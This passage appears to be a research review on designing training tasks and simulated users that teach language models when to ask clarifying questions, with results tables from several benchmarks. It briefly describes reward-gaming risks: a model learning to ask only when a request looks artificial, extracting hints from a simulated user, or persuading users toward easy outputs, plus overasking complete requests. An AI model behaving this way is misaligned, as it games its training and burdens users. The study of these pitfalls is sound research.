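When the simulated user nearly always supplies the missing fact after a mistake, a training episode can teach a model to guess first and repair its plan afterwards, like the assistant that books the central hotel and waits for a complaint. With the ordinary simulated user, revisions cut the share of plans that couldn't be carried out from 48.5% to 6.1%. With people, the share started lower, at 32.9%, but ended higher, at 7.6%. Tang and colleagues didn't train a model, but one trained with the ordinary simulated user would probably learn to underestimate the harm of guessing with people.

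They also built a simulated user that copies how often the participants explained, rejected or hinted. It withheld the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans, and 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented. A disclosure rule could also withhold the fact in some replies to wrong plans, so that the model has to ask for it.

Users can also give bad answers. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) tests models with simulated users who at first give partial, outdated or conflicting facts and correct them if the model asks again. Another kind of user says the facts aren't available, however often the model asks. Training on both kinds could teach a model to follow up on a doubtful answer and to stop when asking again won't help.

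### Different models need different details

Whether a detail is necessary, as defined above, depends on the task. But whether a particular model needs to ask for it also depends on that model's default behavior, which changes when developers update the model.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They used 60 requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included half of the requirements for its job and left out the other half. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

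They then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. In 5.9% of cases, an update lowered the rate of meeting an unstated requirement by more than 20%, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated the requirement. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that are easy to skim. A user who wanted skimmable text could safely have left that unstated with the May version, but it would have been worth asking about with the August version.

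The agent trials show the same dependence. Pu and colleagues tested four models on 31 software tasks from their outcome-critical group. Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 solved none, Gemini 3 Pro 26%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%. GPT-5.2 also solved every task in the divergent and benign groups, as we would expect if its own attempts had determined the groups. Sonnet 4.5 could do without nearly half of these supposedly critical details.

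Tasks that a builder validated on an older model can therefore be unsuitable for training a newer one. If the newer model can guess the hidden detail, a reward based on the final result, minus a penalty for each question, will correctly teach it not to ask. A reward for every question that brings out a hidden detail will instead teach it to ask when it doesn't need to. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the builder discarded a detail because the older model always guessed it correctly, the newer one gets no practice asking about it, even if it guesses less accurately.

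The model also changes during training, so a detail that was hard to guess at the start may become easy. A builder could run the current model on each task without questions, as M R and colleagues did, then run it again with the complete request and keep the tasks where the second run does clearly better. This takes little compute for short answers but a lot for agents. Three attempts at each of Pu and colleagues' 233 candidates would take 699 runs, and those candidates all came from just 13 original tasks.

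Where proofs or solver calculations are possible, a builder needs to do them only once, because the results depend on the task and not the model. When the model changes, only the check for guessing needs repeating.

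## How much to withhold, and how to make a vague request realistic

Once a builder has a set of details worth asking about, they still have to decide how many to hide from each visible request, which ones to hide, and how to word what is left. These decisions determine whether the model practises on requests like the ones people type.

### How many details to hide

Pu and colleagues compared 38 tool-use tasks that lacked one detail with 62 that lacked two. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, both alone and when it could question a simulated user.

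| Model | Complete request | One detail missing | One missing, can ask | Two details missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

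Being able to ask raised Opus 4.5's score by 13.2 points when one detail was missing and by 41.9 points when two were. The average gain across the five models rose from 20 to 34 points. A larger gain helps training because the model learns to ask from the difference in reward between attempts where it asks and attempts where it guesses.

For most of the models, withholding a second detail hurt performance much less than withholding the first. GPT-5.2 lost 55 points with one detail missing and only four more with two. One missing detail is often enough to make a task fail, so withholding a second causes few additional failures.

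The comparison is rough because the tasks that lacked one detail were different from the tasks that lacked two. Pu and colleagues also chose the 100 tasks to include fixed shares of the classes from their agent trials, so the scores partly reflect that choice. Removing one detail and then another from the same task would be a cleaner test.

Hiding several details also affects how models ask questions. Most of these tasks lacked two details, but Opus 4.5 averaged 1.1 questions in the attempts where it asked any. A language model reviewed the questions and found problems with their quality in 63% of Opus 4.5's attempts that included a question and 97% of GPT-5.2's, most often because several questions were combined into one.

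M R and colleagues vary the number of hidden details so that the model can't rely on asking a fixed number of questions. They draw the number from 1 to 15 with equal probability. Their pictures have 20 to 45 details each, so a request might lack only one detail out of 45 or as many as 15 out of 20.

Even so, when the trained model could choose when to stop, it stopped too early, asking patient simulated users about 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details. Varying the number of hidden details probably helps only if the model also has to decide during training when to stop.

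VagueBench has two levels of vagueness instead of a range. Judging by the shares of information that remain, an intent-vague request hides about 1.4 intents and details on average. A fully vague request hides about 4.9, leaving a topic phrase of 5 to 10 tokens. The second level hides more information and also a different kind, so if a model behaves differently on the two levels, a builder can't tell which difference caused it.

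### When a request lacks too little or too much

If the model can guess everything that is missing, asking doesn't help. Pu and colleagues' tool-use set includes 20 tasks in which agents had reliably guessed the missing detail during the trials. The five models solved an average of 94% of these tasks both without asking and when they could ask. On the 50 tasks where the agents had always failed, being able to ask raised the average from 10% to 63%.

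VagueBench's intent-vague requests can hide very little. For example, "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" no longer mentions a summary, but few people would read it as a request for anything else. Zhang and colleagues still count asking as the right first move on every vague request, so they mark down a model that correctly assumes the user wants a summary.

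At the other extreme, the request turns into a different task, like the user search that lost its age range. Pu and colleagues warn that removing more details makes this more likely. Builders usually try to prevent this by keeping something that identifies the task, such as the topic or a few details of the picture. In Laban and colleagues' split instructions, the first message always states the overall goal, which is what an intent-vague request hides.

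### Which details people leave out

The removal methods described so far choose details at random, by importance, or by both importance and how hard they are to guess. But M R and colleagues write that people's omissions "are not random" and that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute vague requests to the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know.

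If this is right, people would rarely omit some of the details that builders most like to hide. Pu and colleagues' formula, for instance, gives top priority to hiding the name of an output file. But someone who needs a particular file name will usually state it, knowing that nobody could guess it. A model trained on such tasks may learn to ask for a file name even when the user left it out because any name would do.

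The most useful details to hide are therefore those that seem obvious to the user but not to the model. For example, a user who has been playing one game all evening may ask how to beat "the second boss" without naming the game. A builder could have a language model rate how likely the user is to think a detail is too obvious to mention, and add that rating to the formula. No published dataset appears to do this.

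Few studies measure what people leave out of real requests, and most record whether something is missing rather than what. The most direct measurement is in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned a standard multiple-choice test into conversations. People recruited online saw questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning and worked out the answers with a chatbot, using whatever messages they liked. The dataset covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations. Laban and colleagues, citing the study, report that participants gave the model the whole question only 34% of the time.

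This estimate could be too high or too low for everyday use. Ordinary users may leave out more, because they have to work out for themselves what belongs in the request, whereas the participants had a complete question in front of them and earned ten cents for each correct answer. But some participants had already tried the question alone and may have wanted help with only one step, in which case it was sensible to leave out the rest.

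*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son et al., 2026) measures how much omissions hurt answers. The researchers collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums. One user asks whether there are more baby dragons besides the three in the picture, without naming the game. Another asks how to remove "this", meaning a metal fitting left on the ceiling after taking down a hook. A language model rewrote each question to state what was missing, and three people checked the rewrites against the pictures. Scores are the average percentage of a checklist that each answer met.

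| Model | Original question | Explicit question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2 | 43.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 57.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 56.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 53.0 | 7.8 |

The missing information in these examples was obvious to the asker, who had the picture or the object in view. GPT-5 could recover some of it from the picture, which probably explains why it gained less than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Web search didn't make up for the rest, since GPT-5 scored 55.6 on the original questions with search and 57.6 on the explicit ones without it.

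The gains may overstate how much users left out, because the rewriting model put information from the picture into words. Naming the game in a screenshot helps a small model even if the picture already showed enough. The sample is also atypical, since Choi and colleagues kept only 0.76% of their initial 86,052 questions, partly because they threw out those that strong models could already answer. Their results show how much omissions hurt performance on hard questions, but not how often people omit things.

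Zhang and colleagues analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Participants in M R and colleagues' study wrote much more, with a median of 74 words in their first description of a picture. They could look at the picture throughout and could earn a bonus for matching it, but they still left things out.

People building these tasks most need to know how often users omit each kind of detail. The closest measurement is Vijayvargiya and colleagues' count of omissions in software problem reports, but its figures conflict. They also removed information at random to make their own incomplete reports, so their training data doesn't follow the rates they had measured.

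### Deleting, blurring and replacing

After choosing what to hide, the builder has to decide what to put in its place. Pu and colleagues applied their three methods to the same office tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash attempt each resulting task three times without asking questions.

| Method | Example | Solved at least once (%) | Always failed | Sometimes solved | Always solved | Became a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
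| Delete | No colour mentioned | 29.6 | 146 | 54 | 15 | 18 |
| Blur | "a specific shade of blue" | 19.2 | 173 | 39 | 5 | 12 |
| Replace with a generic phrase | "an appropriate color" | 27.5 | 151 | 54 | 10 | 18 |

Blurring did the most harm, while generic phrases had almost the same effect as deletion. This fits Pu and colleagues' remark that vague expressions lead to confident wrong guesses. An agent that sees the phrase "the file" will find a file and assume it is the right one. Blurring also produced slightly fewer new tasks, perhaps because a phrase like "a specific shade" makes clear that the user has a particular shade in mind.

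These trials can't show whether deletion leads to more questions, because the agent had nobody to ask. But agents in AM-Bench asked more often when the goal was missing than when it was blurred, so blurred requests are probably harder to notice as well as easier to get wrong.

Blurred requests also seem closer to what people write. Choi and colleagues instructed their rewriting model to replace words like "this", "that" and "here", because the real questions relied on them. A training set built only by deletion, as Pu and colleagues' benchmark was, would give a model little practice with the kind of vagueness it handles worst.

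### Requests rewritten by a model and requests written by people

After removing details, most builders have a language model smooth the wording, with mixed results. Pu and colleagues told theirs to keep the result grammatical and natural, but it still produced the instruction to make sure all cell values "are in their cells". M R and colleagues asked for one to three sentences in the style of a real user, and their road-sign request begins "An outdoor medium shot looks up at a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign". It is fluent but reads like a caption, because it keeps the vocabulary of the annotator who described the photograph.

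Models playing users also tend to write messages that resemble one another. Naous and colleagues compared 2,000 opening messages from each of several simulated users by counting the words that pairs of messages shared. On their measure of variety, real users scored 94.0%, GPT-4o playing a user scored 74.4%, and UserLM-8b, which they had trained on real users' messages, scored 94.6%. Rewriting existing requests may produce more variety than inventing them, since each rewrite starts from a different text. A builder could also use a model like UserLM-8b to do the rewriting, but its rewrites would need checking for demands that the full specification doesn't contain.

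Rewriting can also change the meaning. Laban and colleagues tested for this by joining the pieces of a split instruction back together, once in order and once shuffled. They kept the instruction only if models scored at least 80% as well on both versions as on the original. A task builder can run the same test by joining the visible request with its hidden details. This would catch details that the rewrite lost or distorted, but it wouldn't show whether anyone would write the request that way.

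The alternative is to use requests that people wrote. Choi and colleagues reversed the withholding by taking real vague questions and having a model write the complete versions. The requests are real, but the full specifications are less certain because the original askers never confirmed them. Another way is to give people a full specification and have them make the request, as Chang and colleagues did with test questions and M R and colleagues did with pictures. The builder then knows exactly what the person wanted and can see which parts they left out.

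The second way is cheap. Chang and colleagues paid five dollars, plus the small bonuses, for a session that included nine conversations with the chatbot, or less than a dollar per conversation. M R and colleagues trained on only 290 requests, reusing them many times, so paying people to write them all would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. The main drawback is that people who have just read a complete text tend to borrow its wording. Showing them a picture or a situation instead would reduce this.

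### Testing whether the requests are realistic

The simplest way to test whether artificial requests are realistic is to mix them with real ones and have people rate how natural each one sounds, or guess which are real. None of the papers discussed here appears to report such a test for vague requests. Zhang and colleagues had people check the labels for intents and details, but not the wording of the vague versions. Choi and colleagues had annotators judge how clear the real questions were so they could remove the unclear ones, which makes the set less like ordinary requests. Pu and colleagues list validation against human-written ambiguity as future work.

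A builder can also train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell real requests from artificial ones. If it succeeds, the model in training may be able to tell them apart too, and it could learn to ask questions whenever a request looks artificial. It would then do well in training but rarely ask real people anything.

Naous and colleagues came closest to this test. They ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 2,000 opening messages from each simulated user and averaged its estimates of the probability that a person wrote each one. They used only messages of 50 to 200 tokens, because the detector is unreliable on shorter text. VagueBench's fully vague requests have 5 to 10 tokens, which would give a detector little evidence about each one. A builder could instead test them in batches, where repeated phrasing would be easier to notice.

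Both tests check only the wording, so a request could pass either one and still leave out something that no real person would omit. Checking for this would require comparing how often each kind of detail is missing from real and artificial requests. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although the data for it exist. Chang and colleagues released about 18 conversations for each question, so someone could count which parts of the question people left out of their first messages and set the removal rates to match. M R and colleagues have 456 first descriptions of pictures whose details they had already listed. Zhang and colleagues could compare their fully vague requests with the real incomplete ones from the same assistant.

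Builders can also compare how well a model does on artificial and real vague requests. Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison. For each test question, they compared how often people using a chatbot got the right answer with how often the chatbot did when given the whole question. The correlation was only about 0.45, where 1 would mean that the same questions were hard in both conditions. They estimate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two conditions had been equivalent. The closer the correlation between artificial and real vague requests came to 0.9, the better the artificial ones would stand in for real ones.

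Chang and colleagues did this for a simulated user. Fine-tuning it on part of their data raised the correlation with real people's results by 0.22 to 0.26 on questions left out of the fine-tuning data. The correlation covers whole conversations, so if it is low, the builder still has to find out whether the problem is in the opening request or the later replies.

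## One hidden intent or several valid readings

Two people can type the same vague request and want different things. Someone building training episodes from that request has to decide whether the simulated user always wants the same thing or wants different things in different episodes.

In the *single-intent design*, each visible request has one hidden intent, and any answer that doesn't fit it is wrong. VagueBench and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) both work this way. In the second, someone asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, the table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the model has to find out which year the user meant. In the *several-readings design*, the builder lists the acceptable readings of a request and gives them to different simulated users, as Qulac's records allow.

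### What a guess earns

Suppose 60% of the people who send a request mean one thing by it, 30% mean another, and 10% mean a third. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. A model that always guesses the most common reading scores 0.6 on average, while a model that asks first scores 0.9.

If the task builder always sets the hidden intent to the most common reading of the request, guessing scores 1 and asking scores only 0.9. The model then never learns to ask, and it gives 40% of real users the wrong answer.

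With this penalty for asking, the model should ask only if fewer than 90% of users intend the most common reading. The second request in the table has three readings, intended by 95%, 4% and 1% of users, so the model should guess.

| How the builder picks the reading | Guess (60/30/10) | Guess (95/4/1) | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the users | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Always the commonest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
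| Each reading equally often | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Only the first row leads to the right behaviour for both requests. Drawing each reading with equal probability trains the model to ask about the second request, even though almost everyone who makes it means the same thing.

The single-intent design can still work if the builder has thousands of different requests and draws one reading for each in proportion to the shares. Guessing then fails on 40% of requests like the first one. The design stops working if readings are chosen systematically, as when an annotator writes down the first one that comes to mind, or if the model sees each request so often that it memorises the answer.

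The usual way of comparing attempts at an episode, which Wang and colleagues modified for their personas, can also favour guessing when asking is better on average, even with a good set of readings. Suppose one attempt guesses, another asks, and both face the same simulated user. The guess scores 0.1 higher in 60% of episodes and 0.9 lower in the other 40%, so on average it scores 0.3 lower. The usual method divides by the spread of the rewards in each episode, which makes every win and loss the same size. The guess then wins more often than it loses, so training favours it. Averaging each strategy's score over all the readings before comparing strategies fixes this.

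### AmbigQA as a source of readings

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) collected readings for 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Crowd workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question for each answer, changing as little as possible. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two answers, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the general release. Someone building a training task can use each rewritten question as a reading and its answer as the correct answer for that reading.

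Over half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. In a sample of 100, the most common cause (39%) was that the question could refer to either of two events, such as a television couple's informal and legal weddings. Another 23% had a name or description that fits more than one thing, such as Clay Matthews, the name of two American football players.

Finding all the readings of a question is hard. Min and colleagues compared two workers' answers to the same questions and got an F1 of only 60.8, so they had a third worker review the development and test sets. The training set had one worker per question and no review, so some training questions that appear to have one reading probably have more.

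AmbigQA also doesn't record how many people intend each reading. It treats the answers as equally plausible, but few people who ask when a film came out want the date of its premiere. If a builder picks each reading equally often as the hidden intent, the model will learn to ask which date the user wants, which would annoy nearly everyone.

Builders who also need example clarification questions can use *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), which provides one for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

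### Judging a question by the answers that follow

Developers often train assistants on people's choices between two replies. A clarifying question looks incomplete next to a confident answer, so people may choose the answer even when it assumes too much. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models rarely ask. They propose that people reply to the question and read the model's final answer before choosing.

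They simulated these raters using questions with several recorded answers, from AmbigQA and the larger set it draws on. Each distinct answer becomes one simulated user. For each question, the procedure is:

1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulator writes each user's reply to each clarifying question, based on the answer that user expects.
3. A second model reads the reply and writes a final answer for that user.
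4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who get the answer they expect. The direct answer scores the share of users whose expected answer it matches.
5. The highest score wins, and the direct answer wins ties.

In the Harry Potter example, the direct answer "16 November 2001" satisfies one of the two users and scores 0.5. Asking "Do you mean the premiere or the general release?" lets the model satisfy both and scores 1. Both users answer yes to "Do you mean the first film in the series?", so the model gives them the same date. That question also scores 0.5 and loses the tie with the direct answer.

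Scoring over all the users at once avoids the problem with comparing attempts. But only the tie rule discourages asking, so if 19 of 20 users expected the same answer, a question that also satisfied the twentieth would score higher than the direct answer. Each distinct answer also counts equally, no matter how many users want it.

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable and the other less probable. They tested the models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with GPT-4 playing the user. F1 measures how closely the set of answers given to the users matches the set they expected. When the model asks a question first, an answer counts only if it reaches the user who expected it. The table shows F1 out of 100, with the average number of model turns in brackets.

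| System | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 (1) | 24.8 (1) | 21.1 (1) |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 (2) | 31.5 (2) | 28.8 (2) |
| Always asks, questions ranked without seeing what follows | 28.3 (2) | 30.9 (2) | 29.5 (2) |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the final answers | 32.8 (2) | 36.5 (2) | 33.9 (2) |
| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by the final answers | 24.3 (1.56) | 29.1 (1.57) | 24.6 (1.61) |

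Ranking questions by the final answers they led to improved scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points over using an existing reward model that rates each question on its own. Models that could choose whether to ask did so in about 60% of cases, and they scored between models that always asked and models that never did.

The gain over direct answers is harder to interpret, because asking helped just as much when there was nothing to clarify. The best always-asking systems gained 11.7 to 14.6 points on unambiguous questions and 11.4 to 12.5 on ambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. A more likely reason is that the simulated user has the expected answer and can give hints, since the test rejects a reply only if it contains the answer itself. A real person who wants to know the answer can't give such hints. The comparison between ranking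 methods is fairer because both use the same simulated user, although ranking by final answers may also have trained the model to draw out hints.

The models also didn't learn much about which requests are ambiguous. The Llama2 model's decisions about whether to ask matched the human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It did better at recognising when it could answer a clear question correctly without help (61.9% against 55.4%). It may have learned when asking helps it, rather than when people would call a request ambiguous.

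*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) explains why readings that a model can't answer are poor material for teaching it to ask clarifying questions. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has a different answer for each film version, but a model that knows only one of the films can't use the user's reply if they mean another.

### Guess, list or ask

A model can also answer several readings at once. Berant, Chen and colleagues trained a model to choose between guessing, listing and asking in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. Each prompt states two costs, and the reward is

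reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for each question, and β is the penalty for each word. To see how the penalties change the best choice, suppose one answer takes two words and a labelled list of all three takes twelve. The table shows the formula's results for the two requests from the earlier example.

| α | β | Guess (60/30/10) | Guess (95/4/1) | Ask | List |
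|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 58.6 | 93.6 | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 58.6 | 93.6 | 78.6 | 91.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 50.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 40.0 |

When questions are easy for the user to answer, the model should ask about both requests. When questions are a burden but long responses aren't, it should list the answers to the first request and guess the second. When both are a burden, as they might be for someone using a voice assistant while driving, it should ask about the first request and guess the second.

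If the system trained on whichever conversation scored highest, it would often train on a lucky guess. Berant and colleagues therefore average the reward for each strategy over all the readings, pick the best strategy and train on the best conversations that used it. In a test with one round of training, skipping this step lowered the average reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions from 2.0 to −11.5. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, it lowered the reward only from 45.8 to 44.8.

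After three rounds, Gemma 2 9B scored an F1 of 19.9 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, compared with 16.4 for a version trained only to answer directly. On PACIFIC, the scores were 65.7 and 57.6. The trained model asked questions in 55% of AmbigQA conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 18% when the penalty was 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same penalties without this training, asked more often as the penalty rose (24% to 50%).

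The trained model was less good at recognizing which questions called for a change of strategy. It made the right change in 45% of the AmbigQA cases that called for one when the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, but in only 9% when the penalty for words rose.

The method can work with any distribution of users across the readings of a request, but Berant and colleagues sampled each reading equally often because their data doesn't show how common each one is. Their model probably asks clarifying questions and lists several answers more often than it should when most users mean the same thing.

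### When a list is better than a question

Listing the possible readings works well if there are few of them and each answer is short. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to write up to five readings, each with its own answer. If someone asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model writes one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. The user can pick one without another exchange.

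A small model was rewarded for giving every valid answer to ambiguous requests and no extra answers to clear ones. It covered every reading of 74.1% of the ambiguous database requests, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. Unlike GPT-5.4, the small model had trained on similar requests, but it still covered every reading of 49.1% of requests from a different collection.

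On clear questions about a text passage, the trained model also listed readings that nobody would have meant, so only 40.7% of its answers were correct. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more than five readings. They found more than five in about 7% of AmbigQA questions, including one with 41.

Listing also fails when answers are long or have consequences. A model could answer "Help me work on this article" with a summary, a translation and an edit, but the user would have to read past the two they didn't want. A model also can't reasonably book flights to two cities and let the user choose afterwards.

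### Does a single answer key penalise good answers?

One objection to the single-intent design is that it gives some good answers a score of zero. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in ordinary question-answering data. Five search models made 16 attempts at each of 49,938 questions, and four other models checked whether the evidence supported any answers other than the official one. An answer was accepted if at least three of these four models agreed. Human reviewers agreed with 96 of 100 sampled answers.

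They found extra valid answers for 19.0% of all the questions and 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. One question asks who owns the record label of the singer Rodney Crowell. The answer key lists Warner, but he also released records on a label that Sony owns. Ordinary training would penalise a model for answering Sony.

The researchers then trained one model on the original answers and another on the expanded lists, rewarding the second for giving all the valid answers and no others. The second model averaged an F1 of 48.4 on four sets of questions that need several linked facts, and the first averaged 44.4. So the objection is right about these datasets, though correcting the answers raised the score only moderately.

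But a training episode need not accept every valid answer. If it accepts any reading, a guess always scores 1 and the model has no reason to ask. Zhang, Niu and colleagues avoid this because their reward also requires the model to find the other answers. In an episode with a hidden reading, an answer to a different reading should score 0, because someone who wanted the general release date has no use for the date of the premiere.

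A builder should treat two answers as separate readings only if the same user would accept one but not the other. Another question in *A²Search* asks where an Ottoman sultan died, and the valid answers are Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople. Most people would accept either one, so both belong in the same key. If the builder treats them as two readings, the model will learn to ask whether the user wants the city or the building.

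### Users who would accept any reading

Some users have no preference between the readings. In the 60/30/10 example, suppose a share *s* of users would accept any answer and the rest split as before. Guessing then scores *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.6, which is higher than the 0.9 for asking when *s* is above 75%. A builder who gives every simulated user a firm preference will therefore teach the model to ask too often.

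*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguous questions from open ones, which have one clear meaning and an unlimited number of good answers. If someone asks for a name for a cat, the model should suggest some names. If the task's hidden intent were "Biscuit", every other good suggestion would score zero, and no finite answer key could include all the good names. A judge that checks whether a name is suitable would work better.

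*Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that the same request can be ambiguous to one person and clear to another, so a task builder needs both users who care about the ambiguity and users who don't, even for a single request.

### Wishes that aren't settled yet

All of these calculations assume that users can answer the questions they get. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and state a preference on ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed examples or an explanation at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any preference a participant wrote down counted, so some of these may have been weak.

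They built a shopping test on the same idea. The simulated shopper can answer a question about price, but forms a view on some features only after seeing examples and on others only after an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time after five turns with the simulated shopper. A simulated user who can answer everything hides this problem and rewards long lists of questions.

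*DiscoverLLM* (2026) simulates users whose wishes form as they read the assistant's replies. A user asks for a poem about an animal, reads one about a dog and realises that they want a pet. Asking "what type of pet?" doesn't help at this point, because the user hasn't yet realised that they want a cat. Training with such users rewards the model for offering a draft at the right moment, which training with an ordinary disclosure rule never does.

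In both simulations, the builder decides in advance what the user will end up wanting, so a good suggestion can't change it. Real people do change their minds, like the user who liked the idea of a maple glaze. But if the full specification changed to include whatever the simulated user came to like, the model could earn rewards by talking users into things that are easy to produce. Fixing the specification in advance is less realistic, but it prevents this.

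Preferences can also change between conversations. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models keep track of these changes. With the full history of about 117,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra gave the current preference in 28.5% of its answers and the outdated one in 29.5%. Gemini 4 Argon did better, at 63.5% and 19.5%. Even when a much shorter text stated the change outright, GPT-6 Astra gave the outdated preference in 24.5% of its answers.

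A builder could train for this by reusing a simulated user across episodes and sometimes changing a preference between them, while the model's notes keep the old one. If 20% of users have changed their minds, relying on the notes scores 0.8 on average, and asking "do you still want metric units?" scores 0.9. If only 5% have, relying on the notes scores 0.95, so the model should rely on its notes instead of asking.

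## Complete requests that teach the model when not to ask

If every request in a training set lacks something, asking a question is always the right first step. The model then has no reason to check whether anything is missing, and it may question people who have already told it everything it needs. Builders try to prevent this by mixing in episodes with complete requests, where asking a question only lowers the reward.

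### When a question pays

Suppose that a share p of requests lack a necessary detail. Asking raises the score by g when something is missing and by nothing otherwise, and every question costs c. For a model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart, the average gain from asking is

p × g − c

so it should ask when p is greater than c / g. With g at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. The model should question everyone if more than a fifth of requests are incomplete, and nobody if fewer are. In a training set made only of incomplete requests, p is 1, so asking pays whenever a question gains more than it costs.

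But requests contain cues that a model can use to replace p with an estimate for each request. Suppose one cue, such as the word "this" with nothing to refer to, appears in 60% of incomplete requests and 10% of complete ones. The table shows the chance that something is missing in training sets with different mixes of complete and incomplete requests, and which behaviour scores best when the threshold is 0.2.

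| Incomplete requests in the set | Chance something is missing, with the cue | Chance something is missing, without it | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Always ask |
| 50% | 86% | 31% | Always ask |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | Ask when the cue appears |
| 2% | 11% | 1% | Never ask |

Adding complete episodes may therefore not be enough. In the half-and-half set, a request without the cue still has a 31% chance of being incomplete, so asking gives a higher expected reward on every request. The builder can add more complete episodes or raise the penalty. With the penalty c at 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, so the model learns to ask only when it sees the cue.

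The mix of complete and incomplete requests also affects how the model behaves after training. A model trained on the half-and-half set would question every user, even in a service where only 2% of requests are incomplete and it should question nobody. Zhang and colleagues found that over half of real requests lacked critical information, which would justify a mix near half, but they measured this on only one assistant.

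### Asking rates on VagueBench

The VagueBench test set has 250 complete requests and two vague versions of each. The seven untrained models each asked a question on at most 11% of the vague versions. The table compares ways to make one of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. The Uncertainty of Thoughts method spends extra computation estimating uncertainty before each reply.

| Method | Asked, intent-vague (%) | Asked, fully vague (%) | Asked, complete (%) | Answer score (F1), complete |
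|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.58 |
| Prompt that encourages asking | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning on the best conversations | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 | 0.74 |

When the prompt allowed the model to ask a question if it thought one was necessary, the model asked about complete requests slightly more often than about intent-vague ones. The prompt made it ask more but didn't help it judge when to ask. Uncertainty of Thoughts had the same problem. Only training taught the model to distinguish complete requests from vague ones.

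Whether 5.2% is low enough depends on how many requests are incomplete. If half are incomplete, about one in twenty of the trained model's questions is unnecessary. If only 2% are incomplete, about three quarters of its questions are unnecessary, because complete requests are so common that the model's mistakes on them outnumber its correct questions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to how their method compares questions, which they say discourages asking when all the candidate questions at some point in a conversation are equally useless. Their formula doesn't seem to do this. It weights each candidate by the exponential of its reward relative to the group, so equally useless questions all get a weight of 1, and training makes each of them more likely.

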